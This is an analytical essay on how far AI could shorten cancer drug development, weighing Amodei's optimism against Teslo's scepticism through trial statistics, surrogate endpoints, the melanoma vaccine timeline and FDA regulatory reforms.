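The rule that measuring a cell kills it also partly reflects the limits of today's instruments. In 2022 researchers in Switzerland described Live-seq, a method that draws a tiny amount of fluid from a cell and reads its gene activity while leaving the cell alive. They used it on a few hundred cells. Doing something similar with millions of cells inside a living tumour would be extremely hard, but more intelligence might solve that kind of problem, which would give cancer researchers data they currently can't collect at any price.

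This is a good reply, but it is still mostly a prediction. In the cases above, AI ranked targets from existing tissue data, picked nine compounds out of about 100 and searched existing DNA databases. In every case, people had built the instruments and made the measurements. If AI starts to produce new instruments, the claim that key discoveries could come ten times faster will be much easier to believe.

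New instruments would help most in studying biological processes that happen quickly. A cancer cell may respond to a drug within hours or days, so a laboratory that could measure a thousand times as many cells would learn much more in the same week. Finding out whether a tumour returns within five years can take the full five years, and a better instrument would help only if it could detect an early sign that reliably predicted recurrence.

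## Why human trials take years

In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei repeated his argument that better drugs would get through trials faster. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that he had made the same point in *Machines of Loving Grace*, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then assumed, for the sake of argument, that trials would take a year.

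Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, although in the transcript it is Patel's. She objects that optimists confuse a trial's success rate, which depends on how good the drug is, with its speed, which depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, treat them and see what happens to them. A company could be almost certain that its drug works and still need years to prove it. She also doubts that AI can reach such certainty without much more human data, which would have to come from small early trials.

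Teslo is right that success rate and speed are different, but they are connected. Researchers testing a very good drug need fewer patients, or less time, to get a clear answer. How much this helps depends on what they have to wait for.

### Where the months go

Much of a trial's calendar passes before anyone receives the drug. The sponsor has to choose hospitals, agree a contract and a budget with each one, get ethics approval and train the staff. In 2017 the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which surveys drug companies, put the average at about seven months. Publicly funded trials were slower. David Dilts and colleagues studied Phase III cancer trials that opened through the US National Cancer Institute between 2000 and 2007. They counted almost 300 separate steps, and the median time from first formal proposal to opening was 602 days. (The institute has since set deadlines.)

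Recruitment usually takes longer than the paperwork. Moderna and Merck took more than two years, partly during the pandemic, to find the 157 patients for their Phase IIb trial of a personalised vaccine against melanoma, a skin cancer. For Phase III they planned to enrol 1,089 patients at more than 165 hospitals in over 25 countries, according to Practical Dermatology's *Merck, Moderna Initiate Phase 3 Study of V940-KEYTRUDA Combo for Adjuvant Treatment*. That is an average of fewer than seven patients per hospital, and every hospital needed its own contract and trained staff.

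Treatment in the Phase III trial lasts up to about 56 weeks, according to its registry entry, *A Clinical Study of V940 Plus Pembrolizumab in People With High-Risk Melanoma* (2023). The researchers then keep watching for recurrences. Tufts found that companies took only about five weeks after the last patient's last visit to check the data and close the database.

Only about 7% of American adults with cancer join a treatment trial, according to a 2024 estimate by Joseph Unger of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center and his colleagues. In 2019, Unger's group combined 13 studies to find out why most patients don't join. About 56% of patients were treated somewhere with no suitable trial. Another 22% didn't meet the entry criteria, 15% qualified but didn't join, and 8% enrolled. Reluctance matters less than one might expect, since a little over half of patients accept when a doctor offers them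 a trial.

The Milken Institute (2026), a think tank, described similar problems across medicine in comments to the FDA. It reported that enrolment difficulties delay more than 80% of trials or cause them to fail, and that the usual eligibility criteria can exclude 70% to 90% of people with the disease being studied. It blames infrastructure, incentives and access more than technology. For example, small clinics may have to work with more than a dozen unconnected computer systems.

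Faster recruitment also shortens a trial by less than the recruitment time it saves. Suppose researchers recruit evenly over two years and can report once they have followed patients for two years on average. The average patient joins after one year, so the result arrives after three. If they recruit twice as fast, the average patient joins after six months and the result arrives after two and a half years. Recruitment ends a year sooner, but the result arrives only six months sooner, because patients who join early are already being followed while others sign up.

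### How many events a trial needs

Most large cancer trials measure the time until an event, such as a recurrence or a death. The hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of events among patients on the new drug divided by the rate among the other patients. An HR of 0.8 means patients on the new drug have events at 80% of the other patients' rate, and an HR of 1 means the drug makes no difference.

The precision of the answer depends on the number of events, because a patient to whom nothing has happened yet reveals little. With two equal groups and d events in total, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is about 2/√d. For a reliable result, the true logarithm has to be z₁ + z₂ standard errors away from zero. Here z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Solving for d gives

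d = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

A trial needs about 630 events to detect the effect of a drug that reduces the rate of recurrence by a fifth (HR 0.8), but about 66 for a drug that halves it (HR 0.5).

The table shows how long these events take to occur, assuming that all patients join on the same day, half of them get the new drug, and the yearly risk stays constant.

| Patients in the trial | Yearly risk of an event without the drug | Wait if HR is 0.8 | Wait if HR is 0.5 |
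|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | Nearly 7 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 2% | 55 years | 4.5 years |
| 10,000 | 2% | 3.6 years | 5 months |

The first row strongly supports Amodei. With the same patients and the same disease, a much better drug cuts the wait from seven years to seven months, and Teslo says too little about this. The second row supports Teslo. When events are rare, it takes years to show that even an excellent drug works, unless somebody pays for a far larger trial.

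Sponsors do make this trade. Merck planned to enroll about 1,100 patients in the vaccine trial and 1,560 in a trial of another melanoma drug, and Fierce Biotech suggested that Merck was more confident in the vaccine. But events accumulate more slowly with fewer patients, and the smaller trial was planned to finish in October 2029, two years after the larger one.

A reader of Teslo's essay in Asimov Press objected that she was thinking of ordinary drugs, and that nobody would insist on 15 years of follow-up if a new drug made every patient with a chronic disease perfectly healthy within a few months. That is true when patients are visibly ill at the start, as it was for imatinib in leukaemia and would be for a drug that made advanced pancreatic tumours disappear. But everyone in the melanoma trial had already had surgery and showed no detectable cancer. About 70% of those who didn't get the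 vaccine were still free of recurrence two years later. In those patients, a perfect vaccine would have looked the same as a placebo, so the researchers had to wait for the other 30% to relapse before they could see a difference.

A short trial may also fail to show whether a drug prevents recurrences or only delays them. After seven months, researchers might know that it halves early recurrences, but not how it affects later ones. In the most common type of breast cancer, which grows in response to oestrogen, over half of recurrences happen more than five years after diagnosis, so researchers have to wait at least that long to count them.

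Detecting rare harms also requires many participants. If 500 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. A trial just large enough to prove a dramatic benefit may therefore be much too small to establish safety. This is a serious problem for drugs that healthy people take to prevent cancer, though it hardly matters for people who are dying of it.

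### A disease with good candidates and few drugs

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones and affects more than 10 million Americans, mostly women after the menopause. About a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for the disease. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. In Phase III, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 57.8% of drugs in general. Optimists hope AI will do something close to this for other diseases, but Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs left in late-stage development. That count may be too high, because one of the two named in her case study for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is still in Phase II.

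She blames the size of the trials. Regulators traditionally wanted proof that a drug prevents fractures, and most people in a trial don't break a bone while it lasts. Phase III trials therefore enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The last row of the table above shows a similar size and length for a modest effect on a rare event. Better drug candidates don't make up for the cost of these trials. Raising the success rate from 57.8% to 83.7% lowers the number of Phase III trials a company needs per success from 1.7 to 1.2, which saves only about 30%.

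The case is good evidence that a high success rate doesn't guarantee new drugs, but cost is probably not the whole explanation. Older osteoporosis drugs are cheap generics, so new ones also face the "better than the Beatles" problem. Fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture get any treatment, and few have used romosozumab, approved in 2019, because of its price, the need for injections and a warning about heart risks. Old drugs also make trials of new ones larger. When a new drug has to beat one that already prevents many fractures, the hazard ratio is closer to 1 than it would be against a placebo, so the number of events needed rises steeply.

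### Replacing the endpoint

If researchers could measure something that changes early and reliably predicts fractures, they wouldn't have to wait for bones to break. Bone mineral density is the obvious choice. Doctors have used it since the 1980s to diagnose osteoporosis, and almost every trial of an osteoporosis drug has recorded it.

To validate a surrogate endpoint such as bone density, researchers have to show that when a drug raises density, fractures fall by a predictable amount. It isn't enough to show that people with denser bones have fewer fractures. For many finished trials, researchers plot the drug's effect on density against its effect on fractures and see how closely the points follow a line. The usual measure of fit is R², which is 1 if the surrogate predicts the outcome perfectly and 0 if it predicts nothing.

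Fluoride shows why doctors can't judge a treatment by bone density alone. In a large trial, it increased bone density but didn't reduce fractures. Researchers later found that it changes the chemistry of the bone mineral, making bones denser but more brittle. After that, regulators trusted bone density much less.

In 2013 Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School and a group of academics set out to restore that trust with a project called SABRE. According to ASBMR, the American society for bone researchers, they eventually collected data on 160,000 patients in 52 randomised trials from about 15 companies. At least one measure of bone density had an R² above 0.65 for both spine and other fractures, which many statisticians consider strong, though it leaves up to 35% of the variation between trials unexplained. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use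 of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, drew repeated samples from the data and also concluded that density could replace fractures as the outcome in future trials.

The FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate on 19 December 2025, 12 years after the project began. The project spent most of its first five years finding and obtaining old data. Some data sets had changed owners through mergers, and each company had its own legal conditions for sharing. The FDA's qualification process took the next seven years, from the first letter in 2018 to the decision. Over the 12 years, the project had about $2 million, less than 0.5% of the cost of one fracture trial, and at one point it took money from the National Dairy Council.

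Nobody had to discover a new biological measure or run a new trial, so a shortage of ideas was clearly not the main problem here. Dennis Black, one of the project's leaders, said more staff to handle the data would have sped things up. A capable AI could do much of that work cheaply, including tracing data sets, drafting agreements and converting files to a common format. But it couldn't make companies agree to share their data or make the FDA decide sooner.

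The new endpoint reduces the size of trials more than their length. The Institute for Progress expected trials of 500 to 1,000 patients, lasting less than 18 months and costing under $100 million. But epocrates' *FDA qualifies hip bone density as surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials* (2026) reports that the approved measure is the change in density after 24 months, so each patient needs at least two years of follow-up. Smaller trials also miss more harms. Merck abandoned another osteoporosis drug, odanacatib, after a trial in more than 16,000 women showed that it prevented fractures but increased the risk of stroke. Researchers would very likely have missed that increase in a trial of 1,000 women.

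Cancer researchers have similar hopes for blood tests that detect traces of tumour DNA after surgery, long before a scan could show a recurrence. AI might find better signals by combining these tests with scans and tissue samples. But to train it, researchers need data on patients whose early signals and later outcomes are both known, and those data come mostly from completed trials. Teslo describes this as a feedback loop whose speed is limited by the speed of the trials.

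Decades of old trials already contain useful data, as SABRE showed, so the loop is less restrictive than it sounds. A more serious difficulty is that a surrogate is only known to work for the kinds of drug used to validate it. Osteoporosis drugs mostly slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate its growth, and fluoride did neither. If AI invents drugs that work in entirely new ways, the old surrogates will be least reliable for those drugs. At least the first drug of each new kind may still need a trial that waits for the real outcome.

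### What AI already does in trials

The best evidence that AI can help run trials comes from recruitment. In a randomised comparison published in 2025, Ozan Unlu and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, divided almost 4,500 people who might qualify for a heart failure trial into two groups of nearly equal size. Staff who used a language model to screen medical records enrolled 35 patients from one group, while staff who screened by hand enrolled 19 from the other. The numbers are small and the disease isn't cancer, but nearly doubling enrolment is a large effect.

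AI can also help sponsors write better entry criteria. In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used the records of people with advanced lung cancer to simulate past trials with different entry criteria. When they dropped criteria that made little difference, more than twice as many patients qualified on average, and the drugs appeared to work slightly better. This could help many of the 22% of cancer patients who are excluded today, but sponsors would have to accept looser criteria.

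The evidence on choosing hospitals is weaker. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises drug companies, says AI can identify the hospitals likely to recruit the most patients and speed up enrolment by 10% to 15%. If recruitment would otherwise take two years, that brings the result forward by only about two to four months.

The company Unlearn.AI uses a model to predict how each patient would do without the new drug. Researchers still give a control group a placebo, but they can subtract the predicted differences between patients, which leaves less random variation. If the predictions correlate with actual outcomes at r, the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many patients. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the number by a quarter. European regulators supported the method in 2022 for some kinds of trial. When researchers applied it to an old Alzheimer's trial, they estimated that the trial would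 have needed 9% to 15% fewer patients. The reduction tends to be smaller in trials that count events, as most large cancer trials do.

Some sponsors replace part of the control group with records of patients treated elsewhere. In *Testimony of Lowell Schiller, JD* (2025), Schiller, a former FDA official, recommends wider use of such records but warns that the method can be difficult. The patients in the trial may differ from those treated elsewhere in ways nobody recorded.

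Some of the waste in trials could be cut without AI. According to the Milken Institute, about 30% of trial procedures aren't essential to the main questions, and sponsors collect the extra data out of habit. The FDA is testing real-time reporting of trial data with AstraZeneca and Amgen, and the institute warned the agency that automation might only increase the amount of unnecessary data.

Each of these tools alone saves months rather than years. They might save more if AI took over enough paperwork for ordinary cancer clinics to run trials, since the lack of a nearby trial keeps more patients from enrolling than anything else. Clinics would still need nurses, scanners and doctors with time to spare.

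### Nine years of a cancer vaccine

The Moderna and Merck vaccine, now called intismeran autogene, shows how these delays add up for a treatment that works. After surgeons remove a melanoma, the company reads the tumour's DNA, and software chooses up to 34 mutations that the patient's immune system might recognise. The company then makes messenger RNA that encodes protein fragments containing those mutations, so that immune cells can learn to attack any remaining cancer cells. Patients also receive pembrolizumab, an established drug that helps the immune system attack tumours.

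Transformer describes machine learning as one of the tools behind the vaccine, but calls it a stretch to say that AI discovered it. The trial registry dates the first human trial to August 2017, not September 2022 as Transformer reports, which makes AI's recent progress even less relevant to the vaccine's origin.

| Date | Step | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Phase I trial starts | |
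| July 2019 | Phase IIb trial starts | 23 |
| December 2022 | Companies announce the Phase IIb result | 41 |
| July 2023 | Phase III trial starts | 7 |
| August 2026 | Companies announce success in Phase III | 37 |
| October 2026 | Researchers present the full results | 2 |

DataLookout, which copies registry records, lists the Phase IIb date, and *Promising Results for mRNA Cancer Vaccine from Moderna and Merck* (Park, 2026) reports the August 2026 announcement. The nine years from the first trial to the announcement match the average time Schiller gives from the start of Phase I to an application for approval.

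Yet the vaccine has a large effect by the standards of cancer drugs. After two years, 82% of the Phase III patients who received it with pembrolizumab were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70% of those who received pembrolizumab and a placebo, according to OncLive's *Adjuvant Intismeran Autogene Plus Pembrolizumab Improves RFS and DMFS in Melanoma* (2026). The hazard ratio was 0.58. As Amodei would predict, the result came early, in an interim analysis about three years before the completion date Merck had put in the registry.

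The companies lost the most time in the middle. *Individualised neoantigen therapy mRNA-4157 (V940) plus pembrolizumab versus pembrolizumab monotherapy* (Weber, Carlino and colleagues, 2024) reported a hazard ratio of 0.56 in Phase IIb. That was almost the same as the Phase III result, but only 44 patients had relapsed or died. Twice as many patients received the vaccine as didn't, which changes the 4 in the event formula to 4.5, so detecting an effect of that size takes more than 100 relapses or deaths. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and the companies had to run another trial with seven times as many patients.

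A vaccine that prevented nine in ten recurrences would probably have given a conclusive result in Phase IIb. If regulators had accepted that trial as sufficient, patients might have had the vaccine a little over five years after the first human test instead of more than nine. This rough estimate of the time a far better treatment could save supports Amodei's "much faster", but five years is much longer than Patel's one year, because the companies would still have had to run Phase I, find 157 patients and wait for some of them to relapse.

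Patients waited a median of 64 days for their first dose while the company made their personal vaccine. For the first six months they relapsed as often as the placebo group, but after that the hazard ratio was 0.42. Georgina Long, who led the trial, attributes the slow start to the wait and to the time immune cells need to respond. Faster manufacturing might also have helped by shortening the wait, but it would not have sped up the immune response.

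Nobody yet knows whether the vaccine helps people live longer. The hazard ratio for death is 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.45 to 1.31, and an interval that wide implies only about 60 deaths so far. If the true ratio is 0.77, researchers would need more than 500 deaths to confirm a benefit, nearly half the trial's participants. If it is 0.6, about 135 would be enough. Either way, the answer is probably years away, and it will take longer if patients in both groups survive longer.

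## What regulators and ethics boards add to the delay

Regulators' standards required the melanoma vaccine's makers to run a second, much larger trial, but researchers also had to wait for patients to relapse, which no rule change could have made happen sooner. Much of the time a drug spends in testing is likewise due to a mixture of biology and regulators' standards. The time regulators take to read applications is easier to separate out, and it is fairly short.

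### The regulator's own time

Before a company can give a new drug to anyone in the United States, it must send the FDA an investigational new drug application. The application describes the animal results, how the company makes the drug and its plan for the first trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, must also approve the plan and the consent form. After Phase II, the company normally meets FDA staff to agree on the design of Phase III, a meeting that takes about two months to arrange. Finally, the company applies for approval. The FDA usually reviews the application in ten months to a year, or in about eight months for priority drugs.

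Together these steps take a little over a year. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years from first human trial to approval among 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. If the FDA had answered every application on the day it arrived, those drugs would have been approved in about 15% less time.

The agency has started to achieve some of that gain. Marty Makary, its commissioner until this spring, introduced a voucher that promises a decision in one to two months. Makary (2026), in *FDA commissioner*, wrote that six drugs had won approval this way, including zongertinib for lung cancer. Xtalks' *FDA Launches Real-Time Clinical Trials Pilot to Cut Drug Development Timelines* (2026) notes that the programme has raised concerns about transparency and conflicts of interest. Companies value faster review enough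 to pay around $100 million for an older voucher that shortens it by only four months, according to Lewis (2024), in *Improving Regulator Capacity through Artificial Intelligence*.

Being turned down delays a drug much more than waiting for a review does. Brown and colleagues found that drugs that needed more than one round of review took 1.8 years longer to develop. Companies often cause these rejections by choosing the wrong dose or an unsuitable endpoint, and better planning, with or without AI, could prevent some of them.

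Regulators also cause delay indirectly, because companies do extra work in anticipation of their review. Nguyen's *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing* reports that companies take more than a year, on average, to get from their first advisory meeting with the FDA to a finished application for a human trial. The FDA then reviews the application in 30 days. Some of that year goes to animal tests and manufacturing work that any careful company would do. But the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says that some companies submit more manufacturing data than the first trial requires, and that they could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is required. Karim Mikhail, a senior FDA official, blames unclear guidance and companies' fear that the agency will put their trial on hold.

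Ethics boards can cause the same kind of indirect delay. In the 1980s a trial called ISIS-2 tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug after heart attacks. British hospitals used a brief consent procedure, while American boards wanted long forms, and American hospitals recruited slowly. Simon Whitney, a physician and critic of ethics boards, estimates that this delayed the result by about six months. Together, the two treatments cut deaths from heart and vascular causes in the first five weeks from 13% to 8%, so he estimates that the delay led to thousands of deaths.

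### What the 45% counts

On 28 April 2026 Makary told reporters that 45% of the time between Phase I and an application for approval is "dead time". Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* described this as time spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks. Makary's article defines it more broadly, as time when the company has no clinical trial running. A company between trials may be filling in forms, but it may also be raising money, building a production line or deciding whether to continue with the drug.

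Makary gave no source for the 45% figure. 45% of the nine-year average that Schiller gives is about four years, as long as the whole laboratory stage in Narasimhan's 12-year average. If companies could eliminate those four years, they would save as much time as they would by completing the laboratory stage instantly.

The Tufts drug development centre has measured part of this gap, and its director, Ken Getz, reported the results in *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021). Among drugs approved between 2008 and 2018 without an expedited review, 82% had a pause between Phase II and Phase III, lasting 17 months on average. The average rose from 12 months in the first half of the period to 21.6 in the second. For the gaps to total Makary's four years, roughly another two years would have to fall between Phase I and Phase II or after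 Phase III. That is possible, but Tufts couldn't reliably measure the time between the first two phases.

Executives told Tufts that exchanges with regulators were one cause of the pause. They also blamed themselves for going into decisions with incomplete information, not preparing to manufacture the drug in quantity, and failing to agree among themselves. One company estimated that exchanges with regulators over its Phase III plan took four to five months. If that is typical, they account for about a quarter of the 17-month pause.

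The gaps between trials seem to be growing. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that they lengthened by three months in the latest year of data. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports from the same study that total clinical development time rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, so longer gaps explain only part of the increase.

Makary's definition of dead time can also leave out time spent waiting. The melanoma vaccine's makers took seven months to go from their Phase IIb result to the start of Phase III. None of those months would count as dead time, because doctors were still following the Phase IIb patients.

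These gaps are what Javorsky would call a systems-level bottleneck, but much of the work done in them is analysis, drafting and planning, which AI already does quite well. More intelligence may be able to shorten these gaps sooner than any other part of the trial years, provided that managers and regulators act on AI's output.

### Real-time trials

Makary's remedy was to let FDA scientists see results while a trial is still running. The FDA's two test cases, announced in April, are AstraZeneca's Phase II trial in mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen's Phase Ib trial in small cell lung cancer. The agency and each company agree in advance which measurements to share. Reviewers can then see at once if a patient goes into hospital or a scan shows a smaller tumour (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*). Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer,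 told reporters that the approach might save as much as 20% to 40% of trial time.

Faster reporting alone can't save that much time. It would shorten the five weeks or so that companies take to close the database, but it wouldn't make a tumour respond sooner. Any large saving has to come from joining the phases so that a company moves from one to the next without stopping, which is the FDA's long-term aim.

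The lawyers Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, doubt that slow data are the main problem. Raw data contain errors, and in their experience meetings with the FDA resolve misunderstandings that would otherwise cause delay. They also ask how the FDA could discuss emerging results with a company that isn't supposed to know them yet, and warn of false positives. They are right about false positives, because if someone checks a useless drug's results ten times and applies the usual 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one is about 19%. Trials that plan early checks avoid this by setting a stricter standard for each one, and a real-time trial would have to do the same.

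When the FDA made its announcement, it had received and checked data from the AstraZeneca trial, while Amgen was still choosing hospitals. The agency planned to select companies for a wider pilot in August. By June, MedCity News (2026) was calling Makary the former commissioner, and Kyle Diamantas is now acting commissioner. On 3 November, Schell wrote in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup* that the time saved "remains to be demonstrated".

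The FDA may also lack the staff to use so much data. *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI* (Borfitz, 2026) reports remarks from a panel of former officials, including Vid Desai, the agency's former chief information officer. He estimates that the submissions it handles have doubled in 20 years, and says that their volume and complexity are growing faster than AI can help. The FDA has also laid off scientific reviewers. Review is a small part of the delay today, but if AI multiplied the number of good drugs, review could limit how fast they are approved.

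### Early trials in Australia and China

In Australia, most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the national regulator. The company notifies the regulator, which can inspect the trial or stop it. Teslo wants the United States to copy this for most first trials of ordinary chemical drugs, while keeping FDA review for riskier products such as new gene therapies. She says Australian hospitals take about half as long as American ones to start giving patients a drug, but she bases this on informal interviews with people in the industry.

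Dropping the FDA's review would directly save at most 30 days. Most of the benefit would come from shortening the months companies spend preparing for that review, but they would still have to satisfy an ethics committee with enough expertise to judge the toxicology. Australia refunds up to 43.5% of what small companies spend on research there, so its popularity with American biotech firms is only weak evidence that its rules save time.

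Mikhail writes in FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that Phase I trials take nine months in China and may take up to two years in the United States. He gives no source, and the comparison is unfair because "up to" sets a slow American trial against what sounds like an ordinary Chinese one. The American rules set a shorter wait before a trial can start. Since 2018, a company in China has been able to start a trial if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, or almost three months. In 2025 China halved that wait for some innovative drugs, but 30 working days is still longer than America's 30 calendar days.

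The regulator's deadline therefore can't explain a Chinese advantage. More likely reasons are large hospitals with many patients and a separate route for trials that doctors start themselves. These trials need approval from the hospital and its ethics committee, but often not from the national drug regulator. Chinese doctors have used this route heavily to test cell therapies for cancer.

In September the FDA opened a pilot of its own. Companies will prepare their applications with an experienced research institution and submit them in pieces, so that reviewers can find problems before the 30-day review starts (FDA, 2026). The agency took applications to join the pilot until 30 October, and Diamantas said at a later meeting that interest was strong, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

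Shortening a first trial from two years to nine months would get a drug to patients only 15 months sooner. The greater benefit might be that teams learn faster. A team that has to try a treatment in a few patients, study the results and redesign it could go through four rounds in three years at the Chinese pace, but only one and a half at the slow American pace.

### What Covid-19 made possible

Scientists in China published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December.

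Much of the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines was already done. Researchers had spent years learning to make messenger RNA that the body tolerates. Others, working on the related virus MERS, had found how to hold the spike protein in the shape that antibodies need to recognise. Companies then overlapped steps that normally follow one another. Moderna started its 30,000-person Phase III trial in July, before Phase II had finished. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had agreed to buy them. The FDA reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks. Lewis notes that companies gave much of the credit to frequent contact with the agency's staff.

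The FDA did insist on one wait, for at least half the volunteers in each trial to reach two months of follow-up after their last dose, because most serious vaccine side effects appear within weeks.

High infection rates also helped, though less than people often assume. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people on placebo and 8 on the vaccine fell ill. The placebo group's illness rate was about 7% a year, which is high for a vaccine trial but well below the relapse rate in the melanoma trial. Pfizer got its answer in under four months because it enrolled over 43,000 people, 40 times as many as the melanoma trial, and because its vaccine prevented 95% of cases. Almost any adult could volunteer for Pfizer's trial, whereas a trial like Merck's is open only to people who have just had surgery for a high-risk melanoma.

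Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19, is a better guide to what simpler rules can do. Oxford researchers drafted the plan on 10 March 2020, and within nine days they had their approvals and had enrolled the first patient. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Deaths within 28 days fell from 41% to 29% among patients on ventilators and from 26% to 23% among those receiving only oxygen. The drug didn't help patients who didn't need oxygen.

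Over the whole trial, the drug reduced the death rate by only about a sixth. RECOVERY still detected this effect in about 100 days, although Amodei blames slow trials on weak drugs. By the event formula for trials, detecting it required roughly 1,000 deaths, and RECOVERY recorded almost 1,600. The trial was this fast because about 175 hospitals took part under one plan, doctors filled in a short form instead of the usual thick file, and researchers could use National Health Service records to find out who had died. Randall Lutter, a former FDA adviser, cites the trial in the Manhattan Institute's *FDA Should Expand Use of Real-World Evidence in Drug Approvals* as a reason to use such records more.

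Cancer researchers could copy the short forms, the shared approval and the use of health records, especially to compare drugs that doctors already prescribe. But they wouldn't have thousands of similar patients arriving within a few weeks, or a disease that kills a quarter of patients within a month. Dexamethasone had also been in use since about 1960, so nobody had to establish a safe dose from scratch. Britain's STAMPEDE trial has a similarly flexible design, which has allowed it to test a series of prostate cancer treatments without starting a new trial for each. It started recruiting in 2005 and reported in 2015 that adding the chemotherapy drug docetaxel lengthened survival.

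### Approving cancer drugs early

Since 1992 the FDA's accelerated approval program has let patients have promising drugs sooner. A company can sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Imatinib first reached patients with leukaemia this way. More recently, in November, the FDA granted accelerated approval to a new injected form of amivantamab for head and neck cancer because tumours shrank in 42% of patients. A Phase III trial is under way to confirm the benefit, according to OncLive's *November Roundup of FDA Approvals in Oncology* (2026).

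Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval took about three years less to develop than comparable drugs (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5 years). Some of the difference probably comes from the drugs themselves, since only those with striking early results qualify. The fastest of the 405 drugs was osimertinib, for lung cancers with the T790M mutation, which went from first human trial to accelerated approval in 984 days. But the second fastest, the cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor, took only 1,043 days without accelerated approval. Its maker, Vertex, had already won approval for three other cystic fibrosis drugs, each of which took more than 2,000 days.

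In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of the 46 (43%). The FDA had nevertheless granted regular approval to 29, often because the drug delayed tumour growth. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 had no final decision yet.

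Some of the drugs for the other 26 uses may still be useful. Some trials did not measure quality of life well, and patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides any effect on survival. But one drug appears to have done harm. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to melphalan flufenamide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, after tumours shrank in about a quarter of patients. In the confirmatory trial, patients on the drug lived a median of 19.7 months, compared with 25 months for those on an existing treatment.

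This record complicates the case for loosening the rules further. Drugs that plainly shrink advanced tumours already have a fast route, and the best of them have been approved in about three years. Looser standards would mainly speed up drugs with less obvious effects, which regulators are most likely to misjudge. The exception is a good drug for people with no visible tumour, such as the melanoma vaccine.

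### What patients get for the wait

Until 1962 a company had to show the FDA that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. When the government reviewed about 3,400 products from that period, it found that roughly 1,000 were ineffective. The law changed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept asking the company for better safety data.

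From the late 1980s, doctors treated breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, without first having to prove that it worked. They didn't need the FDA's permission because they were using approved drugs in a new way. More than 30,000 women had the treatment, and some died of it. Researchers took years to recruit enough patients for trials because women could get the treatment without joining one. Most of the trials that reported in 1999 found that it was no better than ordinary chemotherapy.

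Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because people can identify the patients harmed by a drug that was approved but not those who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. FAS, a science-policy group in Washington, published an appeal from a man dying of cancer who wrote that "terminal cancer patients like me are already effectively dead". A useless drug would have harmed him little compared with missing a good one.

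In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. In a standard trial, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial. They calculated that the FDA should accept a chance of about 25% for pancreatic cancer, but less than 2.5% for some less deadly diseases. The results depend on how one values side effects against lost years of life, but they make a good case against holding every disease to one standard.

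### Amodei's proposals and the reply

In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that AI will soon produce more drugs, with larger effects, than the present system can handle. He says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through that system, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. Without reform, he expects AI to "jam or overload" it. (The same essay calls for much stricter regulation of AI itself.)

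Amodei wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI in place of slow experiments. AI might predict how a drug moves through the body, which doses to try and whether it is toxic, so that companies could skip some animal tests. It might also simulate control groups, so that trials need fewer patients, and find surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases. He also proposes "more radical and flexible mechanisms" for approving drugs that work unexpectedly well.

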